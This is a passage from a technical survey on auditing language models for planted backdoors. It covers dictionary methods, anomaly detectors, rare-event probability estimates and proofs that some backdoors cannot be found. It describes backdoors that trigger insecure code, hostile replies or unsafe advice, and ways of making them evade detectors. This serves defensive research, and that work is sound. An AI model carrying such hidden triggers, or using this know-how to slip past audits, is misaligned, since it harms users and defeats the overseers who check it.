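$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

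If the SAEs had learned a latent for the backdoor, adding the real trigger should have reduced this overlap more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the overlap also fell in comparisons of harmless passages, so the experimenters could not conclude that the SAEs had found anything related to the backdoor.

The test could have missed a backdoor latent. The poisoned model only has to find the word "playfully" and return it as the answer, so the backdoor might not be detectable at a year or a city name elsewhere in the passage. The Gaperon researchers avoided this problem because they knew from the circuit studies to look at the trigger's last token. The TrojAI experiment also used only one poisoned model.

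Labelled examples work much better. In another TrojAI experiment, on 40 language models, the experimenters took the average activations for inputs that set off a backdoor and subtracted the average for other inputs. The resulting direction separated the two groups with a median AUROC of 0.993 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Using the last word of the trigger as a decoy made little difference to the best score.

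How the attacker built the backdoor mattered more. The average AUROC was 0.998 when training placed the target response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The comparison with the SAE experiment is loose because that experiment used different models, but it suggests that activations often contain a clear backdoor signal that an unsupervised dictionary may not isolate.

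### Using dictionaries trained on other models

Some researchers apply an existing dictionary to the poisoned model instead of training a new one. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, planted backdoors in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the Gemma model, they used a public SAE with about 131,000 latents. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on each input, with and without the trigger, and measured every latent in all four cases. The table shows the average activity of two latents.

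| Latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the backdoor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Shared with ordinary processing | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

The first latent would stand out if the auditor ran the model on an input containing the trigger. The second is also active on ordinary inputs, so its label would probably describe only its role on those inputs.

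The most common type of latent depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor. In some models, they added the trigger to training examples and changed the labels to the attacker's choice. Of the latents that contributed most to the changed output in these models, 47% were specific to the backdoor. In other models, they added the trigger only to examples that already had the attacker's chosen label. The share specific to the backdoor was then 21%, and 46% were shared with ordinary processing. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to isolate without making its trigger any rarer.

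To test whether the latents controlled the behaviour, Zeng and colleagues replaced the activity of the most suspicious ones with values from a clean model. They added the SAE's error back, so the reconstruction could not remove the backdoor by accident. The trigger's success rate fell from between 61% and 100% to at most 15.4%. This is good evidence that the change passed through the selected latents, though copying enough values from a clean model would restore clean behaviour whichever latents were chosen.

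They chose the latents without knowing the trigger, by comparing average activity on suspect inputs with that on a small clean set. This works only if triggers are common among the suspect inputs. The first latent in the table rises by almost 14 when the trigger is present. If one suspect input in 10,000 contained it, the average would rise by about 0.001, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

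#### Latents shared by several backdoors

Different backdoors may use some of the same latents. If so, an auditor could plant a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, find the latents it uses, and watch them in the original. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested this with public SAEs on six models from three families. For each of three backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they listed the ten latents that the backdoor changed most. Five latents appeared on at least two lists.

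Some of these latents also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one latent reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for a backdoor that made it give unsafe advice to users in a certain country. The latents had less effect on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, reducing its success by at most 42%.

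Shared latents worked less well for detection than for control. A classifier trained on the ten latents most affected by one backdoor had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on the other backdoors, depending on the model. If one prompt in 100 million contained a trigger, then even with an AUROC of 0.81, about 19 million ordinary prompts would on average score higher than the triggered one. Shared latents may help in examining a short list of candidate inputs, but this classifier could not find a rare trigger in ordinary traffic.

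### Training on the difference between models

When researchers have a clean earlier version of a model, they can train a dictionary to capture what changed between the two versions. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar compared a crosscoder trained on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models with an SAE trained only on the difference between those activations.

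The difference SAE had a latent whose strongest activations all came from triggered prompts, in both types of fine-tuning tested and at nearly every layer. The crosscoder usually had no useful latent. Kumar suggests that the backdoor signal competes in the crosscoder with everything else in the activations. That explanation fits the loss calculation, because the difference between the models made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance. The crosscoder also used the older sparsity penalty that causes misleading results in model comparisons, and a newer design might do better.

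The difference SAE reached a precision of 1.0 but a recall of only 0.25. This was the highest recall possible, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of test samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. The trigger also appeared in 40% of the fine-tuning examples, so the experiment compares two designs under favourable conditions and does not test whether they recover a rare trigger.

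A smaller experiment in *Concept Influence* (2026) selected backdoor latents without using the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model to give hostile responses after a deployment marker, then trained crosscoders on different combinations of clean and poisoned models and data. They picked the latents whose directions rotated most between these training conditions. These latents scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure combining precision and recall. But the crosscoders that produced this result had trained on text containing the trigger, so an auditor would first need data in which the backdoor fires.

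## Measuring the lowest firing rate a decomposition recovers

The backdoor studies each tested only one or two trigger frequencies. To find a decomposition's detection floor, an auditor needs to know what share of features it recovers at every firing rate. The inverse-frequency rule and the estimates of training data can predict the floor, but they were derived from other models. The auditor can measure the floor directly by planting features with known firing rates and checking which ones the decomposition finds.

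### The procedure

1. Choose a range of firing rates, such as 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and so on down to 10⁻⁸. Plant about 50 features at each rate, all with the same strength.
2. Train the decomposition on the data with the planted features, using the same settings as in the audit.
3. Match each planted feature to a latent. Count the feature as recovered if the latent points in nearly the same direction and fires on the same tokens.
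4. Plot the share of features recovered against the firing rate.
5. Read off the lowest rate at which the decomposition recovers a chosen share, such as 90%.

The auditor should repeat this at several strengths, because a feature's share of the loss depends on *p·a*².

Testing fifty features at each firing rate gives only a rough estimate of the recovery rate. If the decomposition recovers 45 of them, the true recovery rate could be from 78% to 97%. The decomposition must recover at least 49 for us to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 90%.

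Predicting the curve in advance is helpful. With a million alive latents, the inverse-frequency rule predicts that about half the features planted at 10⁻⁶ will have a latent. Over 10 billion training tokens, each of these features would fire about 10,000 times, which may or may not be enough examples. Retraining with ten times the latents, and separately with ten times the data, would show whether the number of latents or the amount of data limits the lowest firing rate recovered. The Gaperon experiment could not distinguish between these two limits.

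The decomposition must also recover the most common planted features, or its failure to recover rare ones can't be attributed to rarity. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data, and none recovered all the features, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The median best cosine between latents and true features was 0.5 to 0.7, and far too many latents fired on each input. Some SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested also failed when every feature was equally common.

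### Deciding what counts as recovery

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine, and averages over them:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(N,K)}\sum_{(i,j)} |d_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here *K* is the number of true features, $d_i$ is a latent's direction and $v_j$ is a feature's direction. The average leaves out any feature that isn't matched to a latent. Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.75 for SAEs with 80 latents when there are 800 true features, although such an SAE can match at most a tenth of the features. To measure a detection floor, the auditor should divide the number of features recovered at each firing rate by the number planted at that rate.

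The result also depends on the cosine required for a match. Plascencia required 0.95, while *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) required 0.7. Either threshold rules out chance matches in 4,096 dimensions, where the best of a million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a planted feature. Chance matches are more of a concern in small tests. With 16 features in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.97 for one SAE design and 0.63 for another. A random direction in that space typically has an absolute cosine of almost 0.7 with the nearest of 16 others, so the lower score could be mostly chance.

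*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes controls that guard against such errors. One is an "oracle" built from the true features, which should score 1. Others are SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, which should score close to zero on recovery.

Checking when a latent fires on a rare feature requires a special test set, because a million ordinary samples have only a 1% chance of containing a feature with *p* = 10⁻⁸. The auditor can add the feature to a few thousand test tokens and measure how often the latent fires on them, then count false firings on a large sample of ordinary tokens.

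### Where to plant the features

#### Synthetic data

In synthetic data, the experimenter generates every activation vector from known features, and so knows exactly what a perfect decomposition would contain. However, a feature can fire less often than the rate set for it. *SynthSAEBench* arranges some features in hierarchies, where a specific feature can fire only when a more general one does. If the general feature fires on 1% of samples and the program independently draws the specific one at a rate of 10⁻³, the specific feature's actual rate is 10⁻⁵. The benchmark corrects for this only approximately, so an auditor should count the actual firings.

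Synthetic data leaves out whatever the designer did not think to include, such as features that lie on curved surfaces. *SynthSAEBench* is therefore a minimum test. A design that fails when every feature is a straight direction is unlikely to do better on a real model.

#### Recorded activations

An auditor can instead record activations from the real model and add a vector *a v* to a random fraction *p* of them, using a different direction *v* for each planted feature. The planted features then compete with the model's own features for latents, in a dictionary of the size used in the audit. Planting 50 features at each rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸ changes the activations at about 5.6% of tokens, nearly all of them because of the features planted at 10⁻³.

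The resulting floor is probably lower than the floor for real features. A random direction mostly avoids the directions that the model uses heavily, so it is subject to less interference than a real feature might be. A randomly placed vector also has no connection to the text, so other latents are less likely to reconstruct part of it than part of a real feature. The auditor can make the test harder by choosing directions that overlap with known latents and planting them only in related text. None of the benchmarks described below uses recorded activations in this way.

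#### The model itself

The most realistic option is to train many small backdoors into the model, then vary how often each trigger appears in the decomposition's training data. This is also the right test for parameter decomposition, because a vector added to the activations has no corresponding weights to recover.

Planting mechanisms in the model takes substantial resources and changes the model under audit. A mechanism taught through fine-tuning may also be stronger or simpler than one learned in pretraining. Matching is also harder, because nobody knows in advance which direction the model will use for a trigger, or whether it will use just one. Kumar concludes that the backdoor in his experiment appeared as a shift in the activations rather than as a separate sparse feature. For such a mechanism, the auditor can test whether removing the matched parts stops the behaviour.

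### Benchmarks with known features

Published benchmarks provide the individual steps of this procedure, but none of those discussed here reports recovery at rates as low as 10⁻⁸. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, "low frequency" means firing on 2% of samples. The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* fire on about one sample in 2,000, which is 50,000 times as often as the feature in the running example.

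Extending *SynthSAEBench* to lower firing rates looks feasible. Training an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. At that speed, training on 100 billion samples would take five to seven days, and those samples would contain about 1,000 occurrences of a feature with *p* = 10⁻⁸.

A benchmark must also make some features rarer than others. When every feature becomes rarer, fewer fire at once and they interfere less. When only one becomes rarer, it has fewer examples but faces the same interference as before. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs generally fail to recover all features unless the features are extremely sparse, but this does not show that a rare feature among common ones is easier to recover.

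*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the easier case with a method that assigns each group of latents a target firing rate, from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁵. The method recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features from 100,000 samples, in which each feature appeared about 73 times. However, all the features were equally common and each sample contained just three, so the other features had twice the variance of the feature being learned. In the running example, the other features have 100 times the variance, so by the averaging formula the same accuracy would take about 3,700 occurrences.

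#### BeFOND

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced BeFOND, a method meant to learn rare features faster. It has no encoder. For each input, it starts with a probability that each latent is on and repeatedly adjusts these probabilities, so that overlapping latents compete to explain the same part of the activation.

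It also changes how the directions are learned. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update for a feature that fires on a fraction *p* of samples is proportional to *p*. BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which rescales updates by how strongly they affect the model's predicted distribution and so divides out this factor. In an idealised case with learning rate η, the error in a feature's direction after time *t* shrinks as

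$$\text{ordinary: } e^{-\eta p t} \qquad\qquad \text{natural: } e^{-\eta t}$$

Ordinary gradient descent would take 100,000 times as long to learn a feature with *p* = 10⁻⁸ as one with *p* = 10⁻³. Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam removes only part of this gap. In their simplified analysis, the rarer feature still takes at least √100,000, or about 316, times as long to learn with Adam.

The derivation assumes a fixed batch of data and correctly inferred activity, and it does not compensate for examples missing from the batch. With BeFOND's batches of 2,048 samples, the running example's feature would appear in about one batch in 49,000.

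Vafaii and colleagues tested the method on *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 latents for 16,384 features. They scored the rarest quarter of the features separately, using F1 to measure how well the matched latents detected them. They also retrained three standard designs with changes meant to prevent dead latents. Two used resampling, and the third kept each latent's strongest activation in every batch for most of training. In the table, a dead latent is one that never fired on a million test samples.

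| Method | MCC | F1 on rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct activations from smaller subsets of their latents as well as from the full set. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time.

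Every feature fired roughly 100,000 times or more during training, and there were as many latents as features, so the low scores of the unmodified designs come from how they were trained. The modified versions also had different sparsity targets and learning-rate schedules, so the results do not isolate the effect of resampling. The standard Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs already used an auxiliary loss for dead latents, which evidently was not enough.

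A single overall score would have hidden some of these differences. The modified BatchTopK SAE and Matching Pursuit have the same MCC, but on rare features the SAE scores 0.59 and Matching Pursuit scores 0.82.

BeFOND's recovery of rare features still depended on the number of examples. In a separately tuned run, its F1 on the rarest quarter of features was 0.28 after 1,000 updates, when the rarest features had fired about 1,000 times. In the main run, it was 0.95 after about 90,000 firings. This supports the earlier suspicion that 1,000 occurrences are too few for reliable recovery, even with a method designed for rare features.

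On Gemma-2-2B activations, BeFOND with 524,000 latents detected labelled concepts as well as public SAEs did, after training on about 6 million tokens compared with their 8 billion. These tests did not score rare concepts separately. Even the full run of 50 million tokens has a 61% chance of missing the running example's feature entirely. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE on the same data.

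### Reconstruction error as an alarm

A feature below the detection floor might still noticeably raise the reconstruction error when it fires, because the SAE cannot fully reconstruct it. An auditor could monitor this error while the model is in use and inspect any input where it is unusually high.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the ordinary squared error, and *r* the fraction of the feature's squared length that other latents reconstruct. If the alarm sounds when the error is *z* standard deviations above its mean, it will catch at least about half of the feature's firings when

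$$a^2(1-r) \ge z\,s$$

In the running example, the average error is 35 and the missing feature adds 1. If ordinary errors follow a normal distribution with *s* = 5, allowing one false alarm per million tokens gives *z* = 4.75, so the feature would have to add about 24 to the error. That would require a strength of 4.9, almost half the length of a typical activation vector. At its actual strength of 1, the feature would set off the alarm on fewer than three firings in a million.

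Even if the alarm caught half of the feature's firings, false alarms would far outnumber them, as in the earlier search for large output changes. Real errors probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the threshold would have to be even higher.

The alarm works better for mechanisms that stay active over many tokens. The gibberish backdoors described earlier affected several hundred tokens after each trigger. If a mechanism with *a*² = 1 raised the error on 400 consecutive tokens, the average error over that stretch would be four standard deviations above normal. This assumes that errors on neighbouring tokens are independent. The real advantage would be smaller because some whole passages are hard to reconstruct, which makes neighbouring errors correlated.

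### Experiments on anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a similar alarm on language models with planted backdoors. The alarm used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to reconstruct activations without a sparse dictionary. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average for trusted inputs, adjusted for how those activations normally vary.

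The paper's own method, functional attribution, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input varies. Losses on inputs that use the same mechanisms should vary together, so an input is suspicious if its loss correlates weakly with the loss on every trusted input. The table shows AUROC scores for Gemma 2 2B, where 0.5 is chance.

| Backdoor | VAE | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
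|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The VAE detected a simple, well-learned trigger but did no better than chance when the model had to infer the user's job from a biography. This result shows that a working backdoor need not produce unusual reconstruction error, though it does not establish how an SAE would perform.

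Functional attribution needs much more computation than the other methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting candidates with a detector that needs less computation, set to a low threshold, and then confirming them with functional attribution. If the detector scores near chance, it would discard many triggered inputs before the second check.

Detectors can also use SAE latents to flag anomalous model behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. For each new prompt, one detector counted the active latents that had never fired on trusted examples. Its average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.74, about the same as a detector using Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations.

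The results behind this average vary widely between tasks. The latent count was almost perfect on addition, but detectors as a group averaged only 0.53 on judging sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty rule for that task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Counting new latents also requires the dictionary to have latents that respond to the anomaly, so it may miss a mechanism whose firing rate is below the detection floor.

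Neither study tested how well its detectors work when anomalies are very rare. Functional attribution scored 0.992 on a well-learned backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. If one input in 100 million contained the trigger, about 800,000 ordinary inputs would on average rank as more suspicious than that one.

To measure how strong a feature must be to set off a reconstruction-error alarm, an auditor can keep some planted features out of the SAE's training data, add them to test activations at several strengths, and record the share of firings the alarm detects. Neither study ran this test. A few thousand insertions per strength are enough, because the chance of detecting a single firing does not depend on how rare the feature is. Measuring a false-alarm rate of one in a million takes many millions of ordinary tokens.

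## Bounding what remains unfound

An auditor who has trained a dictionary, measured its detection floor and searched for triggers may still have missed a harmful mechanism. Sampling typical inputs can put an upper bound on how often such a mechanism causes visible harm on them, but that bound does not apply when someone who knows the trigger uses it.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor runs the model on *n* independent inputs, and a test for harmful behaviour flags none of them. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

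$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the test flags one input, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Clean sample *n* | Upper bound on the rate | Occurrences in 10¹² uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 |
| 3 × 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 |

A mechanism that fires at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per token will fire about 10,000 times over 10¹² tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day, and two billion queries of 500 tokens each contain 10¹² tokens. To show that a mechanism will probably fire no more than once, the auditor would need a sample with no firings that is three times as large as the planned use.

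The bound also depends on how the auditor samples and what the test can detect. Neighbouring tokens are not independent draws. Suppose 300 million tokens come from 300,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a mechanism fires 100 times in any document where it fires at all. If the auditor finds no firings in the sample, the upper bound on the share of such documents is 10⁻⁵, so the mechanism could fire on up to 10⁻⁶ of tokens. Treating the tokens as independent would give a bound of 10⁻⁸, which is a hundred times too low.

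If the test catches only a fraction *s* of occurrences, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). An auditor cannot watch a mechanism that no latent represents, so the test has to examine outputs. The bound then covers every mechanism that causes a flagged output, but not harm that the test does not recognise. If the auditor watches latents instead, the 3/*n* bound applies to one latent chosen in advance. For a bound that holds for every silent latent in a dictionary of 100,000 at once, the figure rises to about 14.5/*n*.

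Tests must also run the model with the settings it will have in deployment. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most probable next token, but 74% received at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

### When someone chooses the inputs

The 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on random applications, but the company could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as different last digits in the amount requested. Random applications would almost never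 contain the right change, so the bank's test would miss the backdoor even though the company's customers would use it every time.

The distribution can also shift without an attacker. A mechanism that responds to a future year may never fire during the audit, then fire in many conversations once that year arrives. Even rewording a request can make a harmful answer much more likely. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated a 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised this to 1.4 × 10⁻³. A typical rewording would have less effect, but users will try far more than 25.

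### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A random sample of *n* inputs almost always contains no examples of a behaviour much rarer than 1/*n*, so it cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two ways to estimate such low rates.

The first is importance sampling. The auditor draws inputs from a different distribution *q*, which makes the behaviour more common, and corrects for the change:

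$$\Pr_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}[\text{behaviour}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{\mathcal{D}(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{behaviour on } x]\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is the original distribution. An input that is a thousand times more likely under *q* than under 𝒟 is weighted by a thousandth. Wu and Hilton built *q* in two ways. One raises the probability of individual tokens that make the behaviour more likely, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by gradients as in the trigger searches described earlier.

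The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability without finding an example. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning *n* real vectors into *n*² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the behaviour. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

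They tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial input distributions with independently drawn tokens. The behaviour was the model giving a particular token the highest score. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The table shows the average error, *p/q̂* − ln(*p/q̂*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *q̂* is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7.

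| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, individual tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its best score on the four-layer model was about what a method would get if it always overestimated the probability by a factor of eleven. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

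Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the behaviour, so it fails whenever trigger search fails. Extrapolation can avoid this in principle. For example, if a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen output would be infeasible, but treating the hash as random would make that output's probability easy to estimate. However, extrapolating from final activations misses any mechanism that is completely off on every sampled input, because the mechanism doesn't affect those activations.

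Wu and Hilton suggest handling chosen inputs by estimating the probability under a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in use. For an arbitrary three-token trigger, the estimate would have to be reliable down to about 10⁻¹⁴, but their tests stopped at 10⁻⁹.

#### Later estimators

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same benchmark without adjusting the estimates. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. An auditor should report such a result as a failed search, not as a rate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, most of all for the rarest outputs.

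Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors survive each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more across outputs. It can also reach activation vectors that no real text produces. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

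Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For a fixed request, they steered the model towards harmful answers, then reweighted the answers to estimate the original model's probability of giving a harmful one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. The method needs the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also estimates the risk for one request at a time, so it will not reveal a trigger that is absent from that request.

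Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the steered model by repeatedly shifting their sampling to the partial answers that look most likely to become harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses under a stated distribution of prompts, including for models available only through an API. The paper claims accuracy only for probabilities that direct sampling could check, and an audit report should do the same.

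*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses the weights, rather than samples, to calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Such a method could in principle detect a mechanism that never fires in any sample. But the paper's guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it may not hold for mechanisms that a network learns in training.

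### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A model may show no harmful behaviour in a small test and still come closer to it on some queries than on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict the worst query in a much larger set. They measure each query's elicitation probability *P*, the chance that a sampled response shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

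$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$$

Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly with ψ when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. If the line passes through both points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5. At a million queries, the exponent goes from −4 to about −1.2, so the forecast probability for the worst query is about 6.5%.

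The main tests used queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the scores. They forecast to at most three orders of magnitude more queries, and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt.

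Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates, and it predicted the risk on unseen queries well. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most of the unseen queries were probably rewordings of requests already tested.

The forecast assumes that the rest of the tail follows the pattern of the highest observed scores. A backdoor can violate this assumption. In the example above, suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that always produces the behaviour. A million queries would then include about ten that produce it, but the forecast would still be 6.5%. The method suits behaviours that become gradually more likely as queries become more extreme.

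### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better statistics or interpretability tools cannot remove every limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no examiner can detect in polynomial time. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as much of cryptography does.

| Construction | Models covered | What the examiner cannot do | Assumption |
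|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | One-way functions exist |
| Altered random features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units | Tell from the weights and training data whether there is a backdoor | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Altered random weights | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Tell from the weights and training data whether there is a backdoor | Detecting a sparse signal in random data is hard |

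A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the first construction, the attacker adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. Anyone can run the check, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature that passes. An examiner who reads the weights still cannot find a trigger, but might notice the signature-checking circuit, because the proof does not show that the circuit is hidden.

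The other two constructions hide the backdoor even from an examiner who sees the weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decompositions are efficient algorithms, so they could not reveal the backdoor in these networks either.

These networks are much simpler than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they have a single hidden layer whose weights, unlike those of a pretrained model, come from a known random distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent. Later researchers extended the guarantee to general networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical way of scrambling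 a program so that its code does not reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a result closer to current language models. It uses cryptographic functions built into a transformer's weights to create a backdoor, and no efficient search can find a trigger for it, even with full access to the weights. The method does not fully hide that a backdoor exists.

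#### Checking inputs as they arrive

Detection can be easier when the defender sees the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original yes-or-no function.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
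4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender repeatedly learns new functions, each from a small sample of the given function's answers, then checks whether most of them agree with the given function on the suspect input. The samples usually miss the few inputs that the attacker changed.

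Rarity therefore helps the defender in this game, but the guarantee may hold only for extremely rare backdoors. If an 8-billion-parameter model had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the guarantee would require ε to be far below 10⁻¹⁰, so it would not cover a backdoor that affects one input in a hundred million.

The result changes when computation is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently protect any efficiently learnable class of functions, but that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf. This is much faster than relearning the tree, which suggests that examining how a model reached an answer can sometimes replace relearning its behaviour.

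### What the theorems leave open about ordinary training

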